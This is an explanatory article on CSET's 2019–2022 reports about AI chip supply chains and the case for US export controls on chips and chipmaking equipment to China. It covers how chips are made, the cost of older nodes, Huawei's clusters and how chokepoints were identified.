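# CSET's semiconductor supply-chain research and the case for AI chip export controls

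## CSET, chipmaking and export control law

Advanced artificial intelligence runs on specialised computer chips, and only a handful of countries have firms that can make those chips or the machines that produce them. Between December 2019 and 2022 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organisation at Georgetown University in Washington, published a series of reports on what this concentration meant for policy. CSET's researchers argued that the United States and a few allies could prevent China from making its own advanced chips by restricting exports of chipmaking machines, and so keep it dependent on imports. In October 2022 the US government imposed broad controls on chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. People have argued ever since about whether such controls work.

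Georgetown's School of Foreign Service set up CSET in January 2019 to study the security effects of new technologies and advise policymakers. The money came mainly from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that counts advanced AI among the possible sources of global catastrophe. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019) records a founding grant of $55 million over five years and names the first director, Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence community's research agency. Open Philanthropy worried that CSET might draw regulators to AI too early, and that national security officials were already too focused on technological superiority. CSET's chip reports are somewhat at odds with the second worry, since they are largely about keeping a technological lead. By 2021 CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and total funding above $100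 million, and some of its former staff worked at the National Security Council and in other parts of the US government. Helen Toner, who had been at CSET since its founding, became interim executive director in September 2025.

Saif M. Khan wrote or co-wrote most of the early chip reports. The main ones, in order, are these:

- December 2019: Khan, in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, asked which link in the supply chain most limits China's ability to make advanced chips.
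- February 2020: Carrick Flynn, in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, asked which parts of AI are worth controlling: software, algorithms, data, chips or chipmaking equipment.
- April 2020: Khan and Alexander Mann, in *AI Chips*, asked what AI chips are, how they work and why AI developers need them.
- October 2020: Khan, in *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*, asked what US controls then covered and what had happened to exports.
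- January 2021: Khan, Mann and Dahlia Peterson, in *The Semiconductor Supply Chain*, asked which countries lead in each part of the industry and where China falls short.
- January 2021: Khan, in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, asked what the United States and its allies should do with their position.
- March 2021: Will Hunt, Khan and Peterson, in *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, asked how well China could replace imported machines with its own.
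- January 2022: Hunt, in *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, asked which types of chip should get the planned US factory subsidies.
- May 2022: Andre Barbe and Hunt, in *Preserving the Chokepoints*, asked why US equipment makers were moving production abroad, and whether export controls would push more of it out.
- June 2022: Ryan Fedasiuk, Karson Elmgren and Ellen Lu, in *Silicon Twist*, asked how the Chinese military gets AI chips and whether controls on particular buyers could stop it.
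- Mid-2022: Hunt and Owen Daniels, in *Sustaining and Growing the U.S. Semiconductor Advantage*, pulled the earlier findings together for policymakers.

In the same years CSET also published work on permits, infrastructure and workers for new American chip factories, and on advanced packaging.

Khan made the central recommendation, coordinated controls on chipmaking equipment, in the eight-page brief of December 2019, more than a year before the long studies of the supply chain and of China's prospects. Khan called the analysis of China's chances there preliminary and said that a thorough assessment needed further research.

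### How a chip is made

A chip is a set of electronic circuits on a small piece of semiconductor, usually silicon. A modern chip's circuits contain billions of transistors, which are tiny switches. The industry names each generation of manufacturing, or node, in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means denser and more efficient chips. An AI chip is specialised for machine-learning calculations. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind. Others are field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), which engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, and application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which do one kind of job. The central processing unit (CPU) of an ordinary computer is a general-purpose chip.

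Some firms, such as Intel, design and make their own chips. Others, such as Nvidia, only design them and pay a foundry to make them. A foundry is a factory, or "fab", that makes chips from other firms' designs; the leading one is TSMC in Taiwan. According to Khan and colleagues, a single chip often needs more than 1,000 steps and may cross borders 70 times or more before it reaches a customer.

Chipmaking starts with design. Engineers decide what the chip has to do, draw up a logical model of its circuits, and turn the model into a physical layout of components and wires. They then test the layout in simulation. Nobody can draw billions of transistors by hand, so designers depend on electronic design automation (EDA) software. They also license ready-made blocks of circuitry, known as core IP, and need the fab's process design kit, which sets out what its production line can make. According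 to *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer.

The fab needs wafers, which are thin discs of very pure silicon, typically 300 mm across. Suppliers grow the silicon as cylinders in a furnace, then slice and polish it. The fab also needs special gases and chemicals, and photomasks, which are transparent plates that carry the circuit pattern. It then builds up the chip layer by layer.

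Each layer begins with deposition, in which a tool lays a thin film of insulator, metal or semiconductor on the wafer.

In lithography, the fab coats the film with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light, and a machine shines ultraviolet light onto it through the photomask. Developing the photoresist leaves a pattern of gaps in it. The finest patterns need the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). In 2019, EUV machines cost more than $100 million each, and only the Dutch company ASML sold them. The next most advanced are argon fluoride (ArF) immersion machines, which belong to an older family that uses deep ultraviolet light (DUV).

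Etching tools then use reactive gases, plasmas or liquid chemicals to cut the pattern into the film through the gaps in the photoresist, which the fab washes away afterward. For some layers, an ion implanter then drives atoms of another substance, called a dopant, into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity. The fab polishes the surface flat with a chemical slurry before starting the next layer. Early rounds of this process form the transistors, and later rounds form the metal wiring that connects them. A finished chip may have dozens of layers.

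Process control tools inspect the wafer repeatedly throughout fabrication, because a flaw in one layer can ruin all the layers above it. The share of working chips on a wafer, called the yield, largely decides whether a fab makes money.

Packaging is the last step and often happens at a different site. Workers and machines cut the wafer into separate chips, test them, connect the good ones to the outside world and seal them in a protective case. This used to be the simple part of chipmaking, but it no longer is for AI chips, because the processor has to sit right beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Making HBM means stacking memory chips and running electrical connections vertically through them. Joining it to the processor takes further specialised techniques, such as the one TSMC uses for Nvidia's H100.

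### Export control law in October 2020

A government that wants to slow a foreign chip industry can restrict any of these inputs, or the finished chips. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, holds most of that power. BIS can require a licence based on what an item is, who will receive it, or how the recipient will use it. Khan's October 2020 brief describes these powers as they stood two years before the major export controls of October 2022.

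List-based controls depend on the item. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, and an exporter needs a licence to send the items these controls cover to any Chinese buyer, public or private. Most entries come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of 42 states that agree on which weapons and dual-use goods to control. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany belong to it. Russia is also a member, which slows agreement on new controls. Taiwan cannot join because of its legal status, but it bases its own list on the Wassenaar one. The US list also covers technical data. If a Chinese engineer at an American firm gains access to controlled data in the United States, the law treats that as an export to China, so the employer needs a "deemed export" licence before giving access.

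Officials judged each application to export a listed item on its merits. Under the stricter policy, a presumption of denial, they refuse unless there is a special reason to approve. In 2020 that policy applied mostly to end-use and end-user controls.

The best known of these is the Entity List, which then named roughly 180 Chinese organisations. BIS can require a licence for anything under its jurisdiction that goes to a listed organisation, including goods that anyone else in China may buy freely. For chips, that jurisdiction covers practically any American machine, material, program or component. A separate rule covers military uses and buyers. In 2020 BIS extended it to civilian companies that support the armed forces and to many more kinds of chip and machine. Companies on another list, the "validated end-users", could receive certain controlled goods without applying for a licence each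 time. They included two Chinese chipmakers and a Chinese toolmaker.

What about a chip that a Taiwanese foundry makes and sells to China? American law can reach it by two routes.

Under the de minimis rule, US controls apply to a product if controlled American content makes up more than a set share of its value. The threshold was 25 per cent for most goods bound for China, but zero for listed chips other than memory. American design IP does not count once it has become part of a physical object, so when the US firm AMD sent a CPU design to Taiwan for manufacture, the rule did not cover the resulting chips, however much of the design was American.

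The foreign direct product rule can apply to a chip with no American parts if the maker used American technology or equipment to produce it. In its general form, though, the rule applied only if that technology or equipment was itself highly controlled, and much American chipmaking equipment was not.

### How loose the controls were

The gaps were large. The table gives the position for exports to China in October 2020, from Khan's survey of the list.

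| Item | On the list for China? |
|---|---|
| GPUs | No |
| CPUs | No, but their technical data was |
| FPGAs | Yes |
| ASICs for AI | Unclear |
| EDA software | No |
| EUV lithography machines | Yes |
| ArF immersion lithography machines | No |
| Deposition tools | Some types |
| Ion implanters | Some types |
| Etching tools | No |
| Process control tools | No |
| Packaging tools | No |
| Photomasks and photoresists | Some types |

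The chips that most AI developers used for training could be exported freely, as could the software that Chinese firms needed to design their own. It was unclear whether AI ASICs were controlled. The control list had included "neural network integrated circuits" since at least 2003, but Khan thought that officials probably did not read the phrase as covering modern AI chips.

The list covered lithography machines able to print features of 45 nm or less, but it left out ArF immersion machines, even though fabs used them for chips from the 45 nm node down to 7 nm. The regulation calculated a machine's smallest feature as 0.35 times the wavelength of its light, divided by its numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens can take in. ArF immersion machines use 193 nm light, and the best had an aperture of 1.35, which gives 0.35 × 193 / 1.35, or about 50 nm, just outside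 the limit. Fabs get much finer patterns from the same machines by exposing a layer several times. In December 2019 Khan had written that the list already covered lithography for 45 nm and below and that officials often granted the licences. Ten months later the controls turned out to be looser than that, because exporters did not need to apply for a licence for ArF immersion machines, the second most important type of lithography machine.

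BIS took one important type of etching tool off the control list in 2016, after finding in 2015 that Chinese firms already made it. Controlling something the target can produce for itself mainly reduces the exporter's sales, and US law takes this into account. The precedent matters for CSET's whole case because the argument for controlling a tool weakens as Chinese firms succeed in making it.

US exports of chipmaking equipment to China more than doubled between 2014 and 2019. In 2018 American firms filed only seven licence applications for such equipment, and BIS approved all seven. Seven approvals are weak evidence of leniency, but the small number of applications suggests that the control list covered little of what American firms sold. The application figures leave out sales that firms never attempted because they expected a refusal. Loose controls alone do not explain the growth in exports.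 Khan mentions two other likely causes: Chinese firms may have been stockpiling in case of a future ban, and the Chinese government was subsidising purchases of more machines than its fabs could use.

The US government had long been permissive about exports of chipmaking equipment to China, though not entirely without a policy. In 2002 Congress's audit office found that the government approved most equipment licences while aiming to keep China at least two generations, or three to four years, behind the state of the art. The office called the policy unclear and inconsistent.

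Export controls were already tightening by the time Khan's brief appeared. In 2018 SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, ordered an EUV machine from ASML. The Dutch export licence expired before delivery, and the Dutch government did not renew it, under American pressure. Controls on deemed exports tightened too. Chinese nationals received 35 per cent of approvals in 2018, against 60 per cent over the previous five years, and the delays reportedly disrupted hundreds of jobs at American chip firms. BIS put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, but, as Barbe and Hunt point out, the policy of denial applied only to items "uniquely required" for chips at 10 nm and below. The three big American equipment makers told investors that the new military rules would not much affect their business.

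### What the Entity List could do

In 2015 BIS put several of China's national supercomputing centres on the Entity List, which stopped Intel from supplying them with Xeon processors. Chinese engineers instead used a domestically designed processor in Sunway TaihuLight, which was the world's fastest supercomputer from 2016 to 2018. Khan says the ban backfired. Flynn concludes more narrowly that controls on chips fail when the buyer can still get the means of making them. It is unclear whether a Chinese fab or TSMC made the processors, so the case is weaker evidence of Chinese self-reliance than it appears.

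Fujian Jinhua was a different sort of target, a new maker of memory chips that had just built a $6 billion plant. It was one of three such companies that China's president, Xi Jinping, had picked as future national champions. The American firm Micron accused it of stealing trade secrets. In October 2018 BIS put Fujian Jinhua on the Entity List, with a presumption of denial for export licenses. Staff of the American toolmaker Applied Materials left the plant the day the news came out, and engineers from KLA-Tencor, Lam Research and ASML soon followed. Fujian Jinhua halted operations in 2019.

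ASML also left, although it is Dutch. Khan guesses that it saw little value in supplying lithography machines to a plant that could no longer get the American tools that work alongside them. Executives at several Japanese equipment firms later said that they too would avoid Chinese companies on the list, partly out of fairness to American competitors and partly because they feared Washington's reaction. The Japanese government had not told them to, and they did not think the de minimis rule covered their products. The unilateral American control therefore worked as if allies had adopted it too. But that depended on foreign firms' goodwill and fear, and the target was especially vulnerable because it was still bringing its first machines into use and needed the suppliers' engineers on site.

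Huawei, the telecommunications company, was far larger and had more ways around the restrictions. BIS listed it in 2019, again with a presumption of denial. The American EDA firm Synopsys stopped sending software updates, which hurt Huawei because no Chinese supplier could replace them. An executive of China's leading EDA company said it would like to help but did not have the capability. The listing stopped exports from the United States but did not widen the rules on goods made abroad, so some American chip firms kept supplying Huawei from foreign factories. Huawei's design arm, HiSilicon, also continued to send its designs to TSMC, which held that its sales fell outside the ban. According to *Export Controls Chip Away at US AI Leadership* (2025), by ITIF, a think tank critical of the controls, the chips TSMC made for Huawei in 2019 included the Ascend 910, Huawei's AI chip.

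BIS closed the gap by twice rewriting the foreign direct product rule for Huawei alone. In May 2020 it barred foreign foundries from using American equipment to make chips that Huawei had designed. Huawei could still buy chips designed by other companies from the same foundries. In August BIS extended the ban to any chip for Huawei made with American equipment, whoever designed it. Leading foundries needed American machines, so Huawei lost access to TSMC. Huawei had been stockpiling components for a year before the first listing, but in October 2020 Khan wrote that it might still run out of chips.

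## Why CSET held that advanced AI needs advanced chips

Export controls that cut an AI developer off from the best foundries would achieve little if the developer could do the same work on older chips for slightly more money. In *AI Chips*, Khan and Mann concluded that older AI chips and general-purpose chips can cost tens to thousands of times as much as the latest AI chips for the same application. In their view, this made it "virtually impossible" to develop cutting-edge AI without the latest chips.

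Whether advanced AI needs advanced chips mattered for policy because Khan and Mann thought general-purpose AI software, datasets and algorithms were poor targets for export controls, which left hardware as the remaining target.

### From slower CPUs to specialised chips

Khan and Mann begin with the CPU. From the 1960s until the 2010s, engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip roughly every two years, a pattern known as Moore's Law. For much of that time, smaller transistors could also run at lower voltages, a pattern known as Dennard scaling. *The Rise of "Watt's Law"*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explains that together these trends kept improving computing while the energy it took generally fell. Few firms had reason to pay for a chip that did only one kind of job, since an ordinary CPU would soon do that job faster.

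By 2020 the smallest features of a transistor were only a few atoms wide, and each further reduction cost more. The Chinese technology site Leiphone gave many of the report's figures in *The total cost of a TSMC 5nm chip exceeds 2,900 yuan?* (2020). Chipmaking equipment costs were rising by 11 per cent a year and chip design costs by 24 per cent, while the chip market grew by 7 per cent. The industry's research effort, measured in researchers, had grown 18-fold between 1971 and 2015. The efficiency of CPUs doubled every 1.57 years until 2000 and every 2.6 years after that.

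Slower progress in CPUs made specialised chips a better investment, and AI created enough demand to cover the cost of designing them. AI algorithms need huge numbers of simple, independent calculations, so an AI chip does many at once, while a CPU works through them in sequence. An AI chip also uses less precise numbers, which take fewer transistors to process, and spends less time fetching data from memory. Khan and Mann estimate that these differences make AI chips tens to thousands of times as fast and efficient as CPUs. A thousandfold gain is about ten doublings, which would take CPUs 26 years at 2.6 years per doubling.

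A good design still needs small transistors, which switch faster and use less energy. At the same speed, a 5 nm chip uses about 30 per cent less power than a 7 nm one. CSET's companion brief, *Why AI Chips Matter*, puts the advantage of the newest nodes over old ones at no less than tenfold during a chip's typical three-year life. Specialised design multiplies this by 10 to 1,000, for a combined advantage of 100 to 10,000 times.

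The combined figure compares a modern AI chip with an old CPU, which hardly anyone would use to train a large model. The tenfold figure for the node matters more for export controls, because a country that loses access to the best fabs can still design AI chips and make them on older production lines. It loses the advantage of the node but keeps much of the advantage of specialisation.

CSET put the cost of training DeepMind's leading systems at between $5 million and $100 million each, and computing made up nearly 30 per cent of OpenAI's costs in 2017. A company with costs like these could not easily absorb a tenfold increase in the price of computing, though a government might be willing to.

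### What an older chip costs

Khan and Mann built a model to calculate how much more it costs to use older nodes. They started from Nvidia's P100, a 2016 GPU with 15.3 billion transistors, made at 16 nm. A 5 nm chip of the same area would hold 90.7 billion transistors. They then estimated the cost of making and running a chip with that many transistors at each node back to 90 nm.

The cost of making a chip has three parts in the model. The designer pays the foundry, whose price covers the factory, materials, labour, research and profit. The designer also bears the cost of designing the chip, spread over all the chips it sells, and pays another company for packaging and testing. According to Leiphone, these three costs were $238, $108 and $80 for the 5 nm chip, or $426 in all.

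On manufacturing cost alone, newer nodes appear to offer only a modest saving. TechSpot, a technology news site, reproduced part of the calculation in *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs 17000*. A 5 nm wafer cost $16,988, more than four times the $3,984 for a 16 nm wafer. But the 5 nm wafer yielded about 71 chips, while the 16 nm wafer had room for only about 12 with the same number of transistors. The foundry's price per chip was $238 at 5 nm and $331 at 16 nm, about 40 per cent more. At 7 nm it was $233, slightly less than at 5 nm.

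Electricity makes the difference much larger. In Khan and Mann's model, a 40 nm version of the chip costs $1,152 to produce and $3,867 a year to power. The 5 nm version costs $426 to produce and $194 a year to power. Over three years the totals are:

- 40 nm: $1,152 + 3 × $3,867 = $12,753
- 5 nm: $426 + 3 × $194 = $1,008

The older chip costs about 13 times as much as the newer one for the same work, and electricity accounts for nine-tenths of that cost. Its electricity bill exceeds its production cost within four months.

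In January 2021 Khan used such ratios to compare possible export controls. If controls cover every node up to a certain size, a Chinese fab can still make chips at the next larger node. The table shows how much more those chips cost than 5 nm chips for the same work.

| Nodes under control | Cost of using the best chips outside the controls |
|---|---|
| 45 nm and below | 25 times as much |
| 28 nm and below | 13 times as much |
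| 16 nm and below | 5 times as much |
| 5 nm and below | Less than twice as much |

The effect of export controls depends heavily on the threshold. Holding China at 40 nm would make advanced AI extremely expensive there, while holding it at 7 nm would be a nuisance. Khan warned that a 5 nm threshold might have too little effect.

### How well the cost model holds up

Jones (2020), whose company sells rival cost models, made specific objections to CSET's manufacturing estimates in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices*. CSET assumed that production lines lose about 25 per cent of their value each year. TSMC writes off its machines evenly over five years and its buildings over ten, so a 90 nm line has no value left to write off and a new 5 nm line loses less than 20 per cent a year. CSET also assumed that a foundry's profit margin is the same at every node, but foundries earn higher margins on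 old lines they have already paid for. Jones concluded that CSET's wafer prices were too low at 90 nm and too high at 5 nm, though not by an order of magnitude. Correcting both errors would strengthen CSET's case, because old chips would look more expensive and new ones cheaper.

A bigger problem is the weight the model gives to electricity, which accounts for more than half the three-year cost of even the 5 nm chip. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) puts the share that developers actually pay for energy much lower, at an average of 9 per cent of the combined cost of hardware and energy. AI chips made up 44 per cent, and the rest went on other server parts, manufacturers' markups and networking.

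Much of the difference comes from what Khan and Mann chose to count. They used the cost of producing a chip, a few hundred dollars, but leading AI chips sell for tens of thousands. Nvidia's profit margin raises the price of leading chips, which helps anyone who can make older chips at cost. On the other hand, the model leaves out servers and networking, and a developer with less capable chips needs more of both.

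The ratios also change with electricity prices and how heavily the chips are used. A 2026 paper by Wenqiang Lu gives a similar estimate, putting the newest nodes about 33 times ahead of the oldest. In *Compute is not a commodity*, Buteau says this figure depends on the same factors. He treats it as a guide to the direction of the effect and warns against using it as a constant.

Design seems to have mattered more in later chips than Khan's table might suggest. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reports in *Chip performance per dollar* that Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100. The P100 is a 16 nm chip, and the GB300 is made on a refined version of TSMC's 5 nm process. By Khan's ratios, that change of node should account for less than a fivefold gain. The rest must have come from other sources, such as better designs, less precise arithmetic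 and faster memory. This fits Khan and Mann's claim about specialisation. It also means that a country stuck on an old node could make up some of the difference through design, as long as it could get the memory.

### Huawei's clusters

Huawei has tested the argument by joining many weaker chips into one large system. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, notes that where chips can be networked in similar ways, the performance of a single chip matters less, because a buyer can reach the total performance they need by adding more chips.

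*How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*, from the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, compares Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. The performance figures here are based on ChinaTalk's estimate of how fast each system can train a model, which accounts for chips being idle much of the time while data arrives from memory. A petaFLOPS is a thousand trillion calculations a second.

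| | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 384 | 72 |
| Usable training performance | 246 petaFLOPS | 115 petaFLOPS |
| Power | 600 kW | 145 kW |
| Price | About $8 million | About $2.6 million |

Huawei's system is about twice as fast as Nvidia's, but for the same amount of computing it needs about 2.5 times as many chips and twice the power, and costs over 40 per cent more to buy.

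China can afford that penalty. ChinaTalk estimated the three-year cost of a 400-megawatt data centre in each country. The Chinese one, with Huawei systems, would cost about $4.2 billion for hardware, $2.4 billion for construction and $350 million for electricity. The American one, with Nvidia systems, would cost about $5.6 billion for hardware, $4 billion for construction and just under $600 million for electricity. The American data centre would do almost twice as much computing, so the Chinese one would cost about 30 per cent more for the same amount of computing.

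Cheap power does little to offset China's cost penalty. Industrial electricity costs about 6 cents a kilowatt-hour in China and 9 cents in the United States, but even free electricity would only reduce the penalty from about 30 to 25 per cent. Cheaper construction helps more. Abundant power matters because China would need nearly 800 megawatts to match the American data centre, and it has more room on its grid for such projects. These are rough estimates, since Huawei and Nvidia do not publish their prices and ChinaTalk assumed that networking costs outside the racks would be similar.

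Huawei's chips come from 7 nm production lines, and a penalty of about 30 per cent is consistent with Khan's estimate that 7 nm chips would cost less than twice as much to use as 5 nm ones. But the comparison counts against Khan and Mann's broader statement that cutting-edge AI is virtually impossible without state-of-the-art chips, at least if "state-of-the-art" means the latest node. CSET's companion brief used the term for anything at 16 nm or below, which would include Huawei's chips. The CloudMatrix provides little evidence about what would happen to a country limited to 28 or 40 nm chips, where CSET expected serious damage.

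Huawei's larger problem is getting enough chips. When ChinaTalk made its estimates, Huawei had not built a CloudMatrix entirely from Chinese components, and it depended on a shrinking stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* puts Huawei's Ascend line at about 6 per cent of the world's AI chips in 2025. A system that needs 2.5 times as many chips for the same work makes that shortage worse. A node's efficiency therefore matters even where electricity is cheap, because it determines how much computing a country can get from a limited number of factories.

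### How far computing could grow

Khan and Mann assumed that leading AI would keep needing more computing. In CSET's *AI and Compute* (January 2022), Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser asked how long that could continue. Between 2012 and 2018, the computing used to train record-setting models had doubled about every 3.4 months, or more than tenfold each year. Lohn and Musser argued that this growth could not last because training was becoming too expensive, the supply of AI chips was limited, and coordinating so many processors on a single task was hard. They expected future progress to depend less on adding computing and more on better algorithms.

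Growth slowed but remained very fast. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months, while their cost and power use doubled every year. The largest in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had hardware worth an estimated $7 billion and needed about 300 megawatts. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the total computing power of AI chips sold had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, which is also a doubling roughly every nine months. The comparison with the older trend is only approximate, because that trend measured individual training runs rather than machines or sales. Lohn and Musser were right that the old rate was unsustainable, but developers have kept relying heavily on more computing power, and companies have been willing to spend billions of dollars on it.

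If the trend continues, the leading system in June 2030 will need 2 million AI chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts of power, about as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* suggests that the chips and money will probably be available but that the power will be harder to secure. A Chinese equivalent would need about 5 million chips and 17 gigawatts if it had the same disadvantage as the CloudMatrix has now.

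By 2026 the supply of chips had become the more immediate limit. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, found that company leaders consistently named manufacturing capacity for AI chips as the main constraint on their expansion. Renting an Nvidia H100, released in 2023, cost more in May 2026 than it had several years before, even though newer and more efficient chips were on sale. Developers will evidently pay well for older hardware when they cannot get enough of the newest. But the H100 is made on a 5 nm-class process, so its rental price is weak evidence of demand for chips made at the much older nodes to which CSET hoped to limit China.

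## How CSET mapped the supply chain and identified chokepoints

The United States could limit China to older chips only if it and its allies controlled inputs that Chinese factories needed to make newer chips and could not get elsewhere. In *The Semiconductor Supply Chain*, Khan and colleagues examined each part of the industry to find those inputs.

### Dividing up the value

Khan and colleagues split the industry into eight segments. Three are the steps of production: design, fabrication, and packaging (which includes assembly and testing). The other five are inputs that firms buy for those steps. The researchers estimated each segment's share of the value of all semiconductors sold in 2019, and how much of that share went to firms from each country.

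Khan and colleagues could use published sales figures for the inputs, but design, fabrication and packaging were harder to estimate because companies such as Intel do all three and do not report revenue for each. They started from total sales of $444.5 billion. Companies that design chips but do not make them had $106.6 billion of those sales and paid foundries $59.5 billion, or about 56 cents per dollar of sales. Khan and colleagues assumed that fabrication took the same share of sales at all other companies, which put it at $248.1 billion overall. They estimated packaging at $53.4 billion and counted the remaining $143 billion as design. Finally, they subtracted the cost of the inputs from each step to avoid counting it twice.

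In the table, "allies" means South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and Europe. Khan and colleagues lacked national figures for most materials other than wafers, so they counted those materials under fabrication and packaging.

| Segment | Share of value | US firms | Allied firms | Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDA software | 1.5% | 96% | 3% | under 1% |
| Core IP | 0.9% | 52% | 44% | 2% |
| Wafers | 2.5% | 0% | 96% | 4% |
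| Fabrication tools | 14.9% | 44% | 54% | 1% |
| Packaging tools | 2.4% | 23% | 62% | 9% |
| Design | 29.8% | 47% | 45% | 5% |
| Fabrication | 38.4% | 33% | 59% | 7% |
| Packaging | 9.6% | 28% | 54% | 14% |

A country's total is the average of its market shares, weighted by the value of each segment. Taking the rows in order, with 0.5 per cent for China's share of EDA software, the sums are:

- United States: (1.5 × 0.96) + (0.9 × 0.52) + (2.5 × 0) + (14.9 × 0.44) + (2.4 × 0.23) + (29.8 × 0.47) + (38.4 × 0.33) + (9.6 × 0.28) = 38.4 per cent
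- China: (1.5 × 0.005) + (0.9 × 0.02) + (2.5 × 0.04) + (14.9 × 0.01) + (2.4 × 0.09) + (29.8 × 0.05) + (38.4 × 0.07) + (9.6 × 0.14) = 6.0 per cent

Khan and colleagues reported 39 and 6 per cent, and rounding in the published shares is enough to explain the difference. They attributed another 53 per cent to the allies.

The assumption about fabrication costs is crude, but the totals do not depend much on it. Moving ten percentage points of value from fabrication to design would raise the American total by only 1.4 points and lower China's by 0.2.

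Khan and colleagues also rated the United States and China on dozens of products, using a four-level scale from internationally competitive to little or no capability. The United States did well in almost all of them. Its main gaps were in lithography, wafers and the most advanced foundries, and its allies filled all of these. China did best in packaging, packaging tools and raw materials. It was weakest in EDA software, core IP, photoresists, advanced fabrication and several kinds of chipmaking machine. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and those for Chinese toolmakers often rely on what the companies advertised on their websites.

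### Why value is a poor guide to leverage

EDA software accounts for 1.5 per cent of the industry's value, but nobody can design a modern chip without it, and American firms had 96 per cent of the market. Packaging is worth more than six times as much, and China had a larger share of it than of any other segment. But packaging has the lowest barriers to entry, so a customer that lost its Chinese supplier would have a better chance of finding or building a replacement. Khan and colleagues still thought packaging was arguably a weak point for the United States, because 22 per cent of the world's packaging plants were in China.

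In 2019, sales of EUV and ArF immersion lithography machines were $3.1 billion and $5.8 billion, together equal to only 2 per cent of the value of all semiconductors. No other lithography machines can mass-produce chips at 28 nm or below. American companies have a 44 per cent share in fabrication tools, but none of them sells either kind of machine. ASML sells both, and Japan's Nikon sells only ArF immersion machines.

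ASML had 17 per cent of the market for chipmaking equipment, while the three leading American firms together had 36 per cent. Yet in November 2020 the stock market valued ASML at $171 billion and the three American firms at $161 billion combined. Khan and colleagues thought this partly reflected investors' expectation that nobody would break ASML's monopoly on EUV.

### What counts as a chokepoint

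Khan and colleagues call an item a chokepoint if firms need it to produce advanced chips and only the United States and its allies make it. An item can still qualify if China makes a less advanced version. China had several EDA companies, for instance, and one of them, Empyrean, could handle the complete design of some analog chips, but Chinese designers relied on American software for nearly everything else.

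A tool with only one supplier is not necessarily a chokepoint. In 2019 an American firm was the only maker of the laser systems that mark wafers with identifying codes, and the whole market was worth $500,000. Khan and colleagues thought China could easily develop such a simple machine.

In an endnote, they list four signs of a more robust chokepoint: the item is a physical thing that is hard to steal or copy; it is expensive; making it takes know-how learned mainly on the job; and it has few suppliers, especially where high start-up costs and economies of scale keep others out. They did not score each product against this list, but their data are enough to do so for three important ones.

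| Sign | EUV machines | EDA software | Advanced photoresists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to copy | Yes: 100,000 parts, 180 tonnes | Partly: it is software, but needs constant updating | Yes: makers need special production methods and materials |
| Expensive | About $123 million each | A $6.8 billion market | A small market: $10 million a year for EUV photoresists |
| Know-how | A decade from first sale to mass production | Over 5,000 EDA engineers at Synopsys, 300 in China's whole EDA industry | Chinese firms lacked experience |
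| Few suppliers | One | Four with about 89 per cent of the market | Several, but Japanese firms had 90 per cent of the market |

EUV machines show all four signs. Even the three leading chipmakers, Intel, Samsung and TSMC, bought 23 per cent of ASML for about €4 billion and gave it another €1.5 billion for research instead of trying to build their own machines. Nikon and Canon, the companies best placed to compete, were not trying to develop EUV.

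EDA software is weaker on the first sign, since a thief can copy a program. But each manufacturing process places its own limits on chip designs, and Intel, Samsung and TSMC gave the top American EDA firms early access to the details of new processes. Chinese competitors got those details late or incomplete. A stolen copy would therefore soon be out of date, much as Huawei's software was once Synopsys stopped sending updates. This protection depends on chipmakers continuing to favour the American firms. It was also under some pressure by 2020, because Chinese start-ups were hiring executives and engineers from the American leaders, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was funding open-source design tools that anyone could use.

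Photoresists are cheap by comparison, but a small market can protect existing suppliers because a newcomer has little revenue from which to recover its development costs. A government willing to subsidise a newcomer could ignore that. In 2019 the best Chinese photoresists were suitable for 150 nm chips. Fabs also use photoresists up, a property that isn't among the four signs. Khan compared them to ink cartridges for a printer. After an export ban, a fab could keep using the lithography machines it already has, at least until they need repair, but it would run out of photoresist much sooner.

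Know-how may be the most important of the four. In December 2019, after consulting experts, Khan judged that a lack of know-how was the main obstacle for China's chip industry, ahead of a lack of money, blueprints or foreign machines to take apart. Khan could not say how long China would need to acquire that know-how, so the four signs can show which chokepoints are likely to last longest, but not for how many years.

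### Where the idea came from

Khan's December 2019 brief credits two works of political science. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, ask which goods and technologies a government should treat as strategic. They multiply three factors:

Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalisation

Importance is a good's economic or military usefulness. An externality is a cost or benefit that the firms or military services dealing in the good do not take fully into account. Nationalisation is how much the externality helps or harms one country relative to its rivals. Because the formula multiplies the factors, a good that scores zero on any of them is not strategic. An army needs machine guns, but most countries can easily make or buy them, so Ding and Dafoe do not count them as strategic.

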